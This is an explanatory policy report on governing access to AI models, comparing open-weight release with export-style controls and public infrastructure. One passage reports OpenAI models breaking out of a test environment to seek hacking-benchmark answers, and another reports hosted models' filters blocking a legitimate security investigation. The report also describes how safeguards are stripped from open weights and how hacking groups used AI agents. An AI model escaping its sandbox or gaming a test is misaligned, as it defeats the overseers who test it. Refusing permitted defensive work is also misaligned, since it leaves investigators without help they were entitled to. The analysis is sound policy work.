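# Governing access to AI systems: open release and export-style control

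## What access to an AI model consists of, and the two proposals for governing it

A modern AI model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with that file, the model's architecture, and enough computing power can run the model. The developer therefore has to decide who may have the file, who may only send questions to the model, and who gets no access. Until recently, companies made this decision largely on their own.

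Two kinds of proposals would make access to AI models a matter of public policy. One would publish models as part of an open infrastructure, which would also include computing power and data and would stay available for general use with public or collective support. The other would control the distribution of models roughly as governments control weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), through lists of controlled items, licences and approved recipients. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried a form of the second approach on a product already in use, when it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

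### Four kinds of access

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) splits an AI system into eight components, from chips and data to the people who build it. For an outsider who wants to use a model, such as a hospital that wants to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes, the four things that matter most are hosted access, the weights, computing power, and the training data and code.

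With hosted access, the hospital uses the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), while the developer keeps the weights. The hospital can start the same day and needs no special hardware. But its patients' notes pass through someone else's servers, and the developer can filter the answers, limit the number of requests, replace the model or close the account.

If the developer publishes the weights, the hospital can copy them to its own machines, keep the notes in the building, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on ten years of its own letters. The developer sees none of this and cannot shut the model off, though it can try to enforce its licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers a licence weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese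 military purposes.

Weights need chips to run them. A small model fits on an office computer, but the largest need specialised processors, which the hospital would probably rent from a cloud company. If that company refuses or ends the contract, the hospital can take its file to a competitor. Training a large model from scratch, however, requires hardware that comes from very few firms. Nobel and colleagues name Nvidia and Google in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML in the lithography machines that chip factories depend on.

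Training data and training code would let the hospital find out what the model learned from. In principle, the hospital could also rebuild the model without the parts it distrusts, but it would lack the computing power. A developer that publishes its data and code can no longer stop anyone from reusing them, and many developers publish neither. Even Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, declined to describe the data behind its Mistral 7B, citing competition.

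These layers depend on each other. An open-weight model that runs only on a few companies' clusters is still constrained by that closed hardware, as Nobel and colleagues point out, and an open application built on a hosted model is subject to every limit the host imposes. A government therefore needs both weights and chips to be independent of foreign suppliers, but it can try to deny a model to an adversary by restricting either one, at least until the weights are public.

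### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information," which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves may stay private. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data are not equivalent to source code, because researchers do not necessarily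 use them when they modify a trained model.

Weights alone do not meet this standard, and neither do the best-known "open" models. Meta did not release Llama's training data or training code. Its licence for Llama 3.1 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and a further policy lists forbidden uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek placed far fewer restrictions on its R1 model and even permitted distillation (training another model on R1's answers to copy its abilities), but it also did not release the training data.

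Policymakers often ignore the difference between open source and open weights. According to Nobel and colleagues, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan more or less equates the two, and the US government's most thorough study of the subject, in 2024, dealt almost entirely with weights. This focus is defensible when the question is control, since the weights are what let a stranger run and alter a model, but less so when a company takes credit for transparency it has not provided.

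### From internal use to full publication

The idea that release comes in degrees goes back mainly to two papers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) supplied the scale. Both drew on what developers, especially OpenAI, had already begun to do.

AI researchers at the time argued mainly about "publication norms", or which findings, code and models to share and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this too narrow. A model is information, a file that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file. Withholding information works badly for a technology with good and bad uses, because any information that enables the good uses also enables bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about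 offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get replies from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, and those who did had the complete system.

Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through software filters or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering the model or building a copy, since anyone who can retrain the model can train away its restrictions. Both kinds are easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then also change the rules later or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

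Solaiman arranged the options into six levels, with examples from 2018 to 2022.

| Release option | Example, as first released | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Everything; outsiders see at most selected samples |
| Staged | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Whether and when the next stage follows |
| Hosted | Midjourney's image generator | Who uses it, what they may ask, whether service continues |
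| Cloud or API | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, including rate limits and any fine-tuning it chooses to offer |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Licence terms, and any components it held back |
| Fully open | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Licence terms at most |

A developer can also gate several of these levels by admitting only approved users. Solaiman considered gates unreliable for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on, but she thought they were still some obstacle. A staged release can be undone by a leak. Stability AI meant to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

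Solaiman and Shevlane would classify some cases differently. Solaiman uses GPT-2 as an example of staged release, but Shevlane does not count it as structured access, because the smaller versions that OpenAI released first were weaker at everything, including harmless tasks, and users could modify them freely. His distinction matters for policy because a delay and a continuing control are easily confused when both are called "careful release".

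### The two proposals

Supporters of openness start from the record of open-source software. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published the week after the Anthropic order, describes open source as safe, secure and good for growth. It says that more than 90% of the world's software relies on open source and that the economic benefits exceed 8 trillion dollars. Those figures concern software; for open-weight AI, Özcan and colleagues found few economic studies and had to infer the benefits from neighbouring fields. Advocates and sceptics alike seem to find this inference reasonable only up to a point, because a file that needs expensive chips may not spread as software did.

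Openness also lets outsiders examine a model without asking its maker. Researchers who have the weights can run any test they choose, whereas those using a hosted model can mostly just submit questions and may have their accounts revoked. Each step toward open release on Solaiman's scale makes a model easier to audit but its misuse harder to control.

Independence is another argument for open release, and it became much stronger in June 2026. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper on the use of foreign models in critical infrastructure, and it starts from the fact that the US government has shown it can have such models withdrawn from service. Such an order would not affect a British hospital running published weights on its own server.

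Many supporters of open release also argue that it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Shevlane doubts that wider access to models spreads power in this way. A published model lets each user do as they like with it, but gives them no control over what others do. Those who already have authority, data or money may also gain the most from it. When handcuffs become widely available, the police still make the arrests, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to letting developers set the rules. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the standards for access.

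The case for export-style control begins with dual use. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of information-security and audit professionals, compares the most capable AI models with encryption because both can help attackers as well as defenders. If a tool can't be made safe for everyone to use, someone has to decide who gets access. Export law already does this for other sensitive goods, by destination, recipient and purpose, and unlike voluntary restraint, it binds every supplier in the country. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, though they propose tying openness to demonstrated safety rather than export licensing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the Anthropic order was justified on similar grounds, namely that the technology was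 essential to US national security and that adversaries might exploit a suspected flaw in the models' safeguards.

The main disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety, because a developer cannot recall a model once it is published. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should be a last resort and should rest on confident evidence. Caution is the stronger position if publication is permanent and restrictions are temporary, but restrictions can also have lasting effects, for instance if customers switch to foreign models and don't return.

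### Weapons rules and dual-use rules

People who want models controlled "like weapons" could mean either of two very different bodies of US law. One, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), applies to items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles and combat aircraft, and to the related technical data. Exporters need approval from the State Department, which administers the regulations, for nearly every destination, including allies, unless a specific exemption applies. The department's policy is to refuse exports to China. Companies that make listed items generally have to register with the department even if they never export.

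The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with dual-use items. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use, so a machine that can go to Germany without a licence may need one for China. Most ordinary commercial goods need no licence for most destinations.

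Until the end of 1996, the US government treated strong commercial encryption as a munition. It then moved most of it to the dual-use list and later relaxed the rules further. According to ISACA, the dispute over encryption was about whether a product could leave the country, but with AI a government can now have a hosted service withdrawn altogether.

The Commerce Secretary's order to Anthropic cited "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the 2018 statute behind the dual-use rules. The order was therefore not legally a weapons control, though its breadth made it look more like one, since it excluded every foreign national, including those from allied countries. "Export-style" is the safer term for the proposals as a group, with ITAR and EAR reserved for the specific rules.

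### Who favours which, and what they stand to gain

Many researchers and smaller developers support openness, and so do large companies with a commercial interest in it. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of Llama as a calculated move, since free models draw outside developers to Meta's designs, undercut rivals such as OpenAI that charge for access, and help with recruitment. Cloud companies earn money when customers run models for themselves, and both Google and Microsoft have adapted their services to the models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open releases. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* argues that policymakers should protect and promote American open models because China now leads in open development. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, many of which would presumably rather build on a free model than pay a competitor for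 one.

Rivalry with China also shapes the argument of *Model Panic*, from the US think tank R Street Institute. The Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight GLM 5.2 the day after the Anthropic order, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of other companies' models. Governments outside the United States have a simpler motive, which is to avoid depending on a service that Washington can cut off. RUSI, a British defence think tank, mentions Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

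Export-style control appeals first to national-security officials, who are responsible for what an adversary does with a model, not for a company's lost sales. Developers of closed models also have reasons to support it. AI Frontiers argues that licensing and export rules burden them less than open developers, because a company that keeps custody of its model can comply. Leicht's *Cut Off* adds that theft and distillation give them a business reason to limit access: if competitors can train on a leading model's answers, its developer will struggle to earn back its investment. RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the US government may itself be worth money.

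That interest extends to rules against publishing weights, which hurt a closed developer's competitors, but not to rules against serving foreigners, which hurt its own sales. To comply with a rule of the second kind, Anthropic suspended the two models for all customers. Companies have also changed sides. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded in January 2025 that his company may have been on the "wrong side of history" about openness, and it released an open-weight model that August. A few days before that release, Mark Zuckerberg, until then the most prominent advocate of open models among the large American companies, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

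## What happens after model weights are published

A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw one that others have copied. Much of the argument over open release is therefore about how much control remains after the weights are published. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is a useful example because a security team was relying on it in an emergency within weeks of its release.

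### From upload to deployment

A release usually begins with an upload to a hosting platform. Z.ai, for example, put GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face. Forkast reports that the model has 744 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice.

The hosting platform can refuse a model or take it down. Gorwa and Veale (2023) record in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited the underlying project's licence. For GLM-5.2, they would have to cite the platform's own rules, because the MIT licence forbids no particular use. A takedown only stops new downloads from that site.

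The developer loses the most control when people download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can then no longer watch how people use the model, notice patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, so these are partly admissions by a company that publishes weights. Z.ai has no account to suspend when someone runs GLM-5.2 on a private server. If the company finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If many applications are built on the same few models, they may all keep the same flaw.

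Many users then shrink the model. At 16 bits per number, 744 billion numbers take up about 1.5 terabytes. Quantisation, a common compression method, stores each number less precisely, and at 4 bits the file shrinks to about 370 gigabytes. The model then needs fewer chips, though its answers may get somewhat worse. The compressed copy is also a different file, so a platform can't find it just by searching for exact duplicates of the original. Compression may also disturb the model's safeguards, and Tse and colleagues list it among the changes developers should test for before release.

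A hospital that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its discharge letters to improve them may also unintentionally weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have seen this happen with harmless training data, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. People can also deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its refusals.

Users upload many of these altered versions, called derivatives, back to the platforms. Once one competent team has stripped a model's safeguards, people without that skill can therefore download the result. Some developers try to prevent misuse through licence terms, but Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people re-upload derivatives. Even where the terms remain, a developer may struggle to enforce them. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that such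 licences depend on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. He still expects private companies to comply, because breaking a licence exposes them to legal risk.

Some control returns when a third party deploys the model. A company that runs GLM-5.2 for its customers can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, as Z.ai does on its own service. The company is also responsible for its product under the laws that govern its business, so a hospital that got the model for free is still responsible for its patients' notes. Tse and colleagues concede that the law has not settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model to do harm. A person who runs the model privately can switch off any added filter and leave out the labels that mark text or images as machine-made. The controls that remain after publication mostly bind people whom a court can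 reach and do little to stop an anonymous attacker or a foreign intelligence service.

### How long safeguards last

The main protection left against users like these is whatever the developer trained into the weights. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but these protections are weak. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid refusal training. Leading unlearning methods failed after further training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, apparently because unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

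In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues compared the biochemical and cyber capabilities of open models with their safeguards intact and with them removed. They tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference grew with model size. So the larger an open model is, the less people can tell from its normal behaviour what an attacker could get out of it.

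Removing dangerous material before training works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on such text. The models showed substantial resistance through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), outperforming safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

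This is probably the most encouraging result in the field, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. And biology may be an easier case than hacking, because facts about dangerous pathogens are in a fairly separate part of the literature. Breaking into computers takes much the same knowledge as programming them, so a model that had never seen that knowledge would presumably be a poor programmer.

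Other researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, or to confine selected abilities to a part of the model that the developer can withhold at release. The second method has so far worked only at small scale, according to Tse and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, still listed durable safeguards as an unsolved problem in March 2026. For now, a careful developer has to judge a release on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards.

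### Marginal risk

Even a model without safeguards may add little danger if attackers can already do the same things with other tools. The marginal risk of a release is how much more harm is expected with it than without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for assessing this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst first specifies a threat, such as phishing emails written by a model, and asks how much phishing there already is and how well spam filters and other defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model increases the threat beyond what existing tools allow, and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate.

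Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, then compared it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. The trained version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The design is sound because it tests the version an attacker would build, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

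The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can refuse a request or close an account, so a comparison with other open models is a better measure of the effect of publishing. The baseline also shifts with each release. If each of ten successive releases raises the expected harm by 2%, each looks acceptable by itself, but together they raise it by about 22%. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the trend periodically, although no single developer is responsible for the total. They also observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, which makes claims of low marginal risk hard to check.

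### Attack and defence in 2026

In late October 2026 CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, reported that a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and US defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used a program called ARTEX, which gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

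It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives the company's much larger figure of about 140 compromised targets, but this includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence. The same article gives the clearest measure of what AI added. A hacker at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the main threat was greater speed and scale, and that well-prepared organisations could still detect such attacks.

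The campaign shows that DeepSeek's model is useful to attackers, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of publishing weights. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Vapor Panda may have cut its costs by running language models on its own systems. It may equally have used DeepSeek's hosted service, in which case DeepSeek could have cut off its access. ARTEX can apparently also connect to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to documentation described in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so the group might have managed without an open model, though perhaps at a higher price and with more refusals to get around. Like published weights, ARTEX itself has proved hard to recall. Its author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

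Those extra refusals may matter. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers want Western models but find their guardrails much harder to bypass. They like DeepSeek because it is cheap, adaptable and lightly guarded. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, although it is unclear from the rise alone how much the models contributed. The researchers had not yet seen an attack that used Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese open-weight model, and believed hackers found it too expensive to run. If they are right, hardware costs still limit some attackers once the developer can no longer control the model.

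In July 2026 an open-weight model helped Hugging Face's security team investigate a break-in by AI agents. The team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

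Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it. Fortune (2026) refers to an unnamed model from a leading US company, while the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable. The models behind the intrusion were also closed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to one of its own evaluations, in which it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The models had broken out of the test environment to look for the answers to a hacking benchmark.

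Defenders benefit from having a capable model ready on their own machines, but this doesn't require every model to be open. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme for approved defenders. Earlier approval could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the credentials to an outside company. A small firm, though, might not have the chips to run a 744-billion-parameter model during an attack.

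### Managing the risk before release

Since a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights, it has to manage most of the risk beforehand. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, provided the risk stays acceptable even after others modify it. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and withhold a red-zone model. To place a model, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it and what they could make it do after further training, and weighs these against society's ability to absorb the harm. By this reasoning, an open model becomes too dangerous at a lower capability than a hosted one.

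Z.ai had already used a similar staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through its API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework's weak point is that developers apply it to themselves. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement without setting a threshold for each factor, so a company that wants to publish has wide discretion to decide that it may. Companies also don't always publish their assessments. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

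### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed four basic duties on developers that bring a new general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) to the EU market. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties for open-source models. Developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there if their model is open-source.

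To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. GLM-5.2's MIT licence meets the licensing condition. Llama's licence probably does not, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.

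The waiver makes sense because publication already gives regulators and other companies much of what the documents would contain. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the model was trained on, so the duties on copyright and training data remain.

The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses 40 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens comes to 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must provide the full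 documentation, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Openness is no substitute for these duties, because it doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous, and the Act's preamble warns that compliance may be harder after an open-source release. The developer must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. How the developer should report incidents it cannot see is less clear. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

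Someone who modifies a published model can also legally become its provider, with duties of their own, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so by this measure someone who does this would not normally count as a provider.

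## Open models as publicly supported infrastructure

A hospital that builds its discharge-letter software on a free, published model can depend on that software only if someone is paid to maintain the model and the program that runs it. Within two years, the hospital's doctors will be prescribing drugs that were not in the model's training data, and someone will probably have found a security hole in the program.

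### What a published model needs

A model becomes infrastructure when people can rely on it to stay available and usable. This takes steady funding for later versions as well as the first, and shared computing power to train them. Someone has to host the model files and, ideally, a running service for users without suitable chips. Users also need documentation of what the model can do and where it fails, and an organisation that takes reports of flaws and announces how long support will last.

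Maintenance is the least familiar part, because maintaining a model differs from maintaining the software around it. Engineers can patch the software, but to correct the model they generally have to train it further, which produces a new file that may behave differently on tasks nobody meant to change. The hospital then has to test its discharge letters again before it switches to the new file.

The usual precedent for treating open models as infrastructure is open-source software. A letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026) notes that even the US military relies on it. But software is easier to maintain collectively, because a volunteer can fix one line of a program and send the fix to everyone. Improving a model usually requires another training run, which someone has to pay for all at once.

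Even for open-source software, upkeep is hard to fund. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has a section on support for maintainers of critical open-source software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security of the open-source ecosystem.

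### Apertus, the NAIRR and the gigafactories

Switzerland's Apertus comes close to having all these parts. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the method for rebuilding the training data, all under terms that allow commercial use. Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, a little below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

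The ETH Domain, the federal group of universities and research institutes, committed 20 million Swiss francs in funding for 2025 to 2028. The wider Swiss AI Initiative also received more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth over $20 million, roughly as much as the cash. Users can download the model files from Hugging Face or use a version hosted by Swisscom, the mostly state-owned telecoms company.

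The developers also planned for upkeep with a filter that can remove personal data from the model's answers when people ask for its deletion. They advise users to fetch the latest filter every six months but can't make them do so. In 2026 Apertus is in the second year of its four-year grant, so nobody has yet had to decide who will pay for it after 2028. Apertus is also limited by its size, as even the larger version has less than a tenth of GLM-5.2's parameters. It is a credible base for translation or public-sector text work, but the Swiss budget was not enough to produce a rival to the leading commercial models.

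The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers the means to build and study models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run it as a pilot since January 2024, together with other agencies and with companies that donate computing time. A federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has operated on far less. The NSF supports open models more directly through a project led by the non-profit Ai2. In August 2025, the NSF committed $75 million to the project and Nvidia committed $77 million.

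In late 2026 the NAIRR still had no permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* announced a package that included the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would provide one. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, though Obernolte hoped to combine them with others for a vote in December. A separate proposal, described in the We Vote Project's *American Leadership in AI Act*, would create the resource with private funding. The CREATE AI Act would settle who runs the NAIRR, but Congress would still have to approve the funding separately.

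Each of the EU's planned AI gigafactories would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about ten times as many as Alps. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them in February 2025, raised the number to as many as five that April, and received 76 expressions of interest by the summer. EU governments adopted the legal basis in January 2026. The EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, the participating countries would contribute at least as much, and private investors would cover most of the rest.

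Those investors will want paying customers, and a customer may use the chips to train a closed model. Public money for computing power therefore guarantees an open model only if the funder makes publication a condition. Too strict a condition could drive away the companies whose money the project needs. The Swiss avoided this problem because the same public institutions owned the computer and built the model.

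### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would have the government promote open models rather than build them. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models, coordinate with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help these models compete at home and abroad.

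The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and risks to personal data, company data and supply-chain security. It would publish the results and compare the foreign models' adoption, cost and performance with those of "qualified" American ones. A model qualifies only if US persons developed it and made it available. Models from covered nations, or from entities they control, are excluded.

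That definition could be hard to apply. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If a Californian company trains Alibaba's Qwen further, the Commerce Department would have to decide which country developed the result. Apertus would fall into neither category, although a buyer worried about Chinese software might find it a good alternative.

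The public comparisons could be useful, since a hospital can't easily test a dozen models for security flaws. They would be more convincing if the department applied the same tests to American models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill of double standards because it promotes American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper isn't neutral, since it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but a foreign government deciding which model to trust might well raise the same objection.

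The bill's larger weakness is that better promotion helps only models that have already been released. Evans's summary lists no grants for training or maintaining models and no requirement that companies release them.

The bill has also made little progress. It was introduced on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it on 1 September, sending it to the full committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. By then the Democrats will control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) see a mandate to act on AI but find it unclear what form the action will take.

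### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, made a more ambitious proposal in October 2026. The institute observes that American companies publish open models when it suits them, so developers can't plan around the next release. Meanwhile, those developers are turning to Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Licences probably contribute to this. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

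The leading American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary busy customer's use. A distiller who also spreads the work across several companies is even harder for any one of them to detect.

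If the companies compared records, they might see the pattern. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and if three leading laboratories jointly refused to serve a customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A Manhattan Institute proposal would give the companies the antitrust protection they want in return for regular open releases.

In outline, the trade would have Congress pass the safe harbour and let each laboratory choose whether to claim it. A laboratory that claimed it would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Before each release, independent evaluators would assess the model's risks, and the laboratory would publish the weights only if the model passed. Cloud companies could then all offer the same model, and competition between them would push its price towards the cost of the computing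 power. The laboratories could keep their newest models closed, and the government would not have to train or buy anything.

The first difficulty is that the safe harbour may not be worth enough to the laboratories. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange threat intelligence without antitrust liability. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, and the draft from Obernolte and Trahan would renew it, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. That law doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, so the laboratories would still gain from something broader. But every protection Congress grants separately leaves it with less to trade. A laboratory that values its models much more than the protection can decline, and if the largest one does, the others lose much of the benefit of pooling their records.

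The Manhattan Institute accepts that each released model must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It believes such models exist, though the range may be narrow. According to UK AI Security Institute figures it cites, the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If the gap is five months, an American model published nine months after its debut would arrive about four months behind its Chinese competitors. To be competitive, the laboratory would have to publish the model sooner, while many customers were still paying for it.

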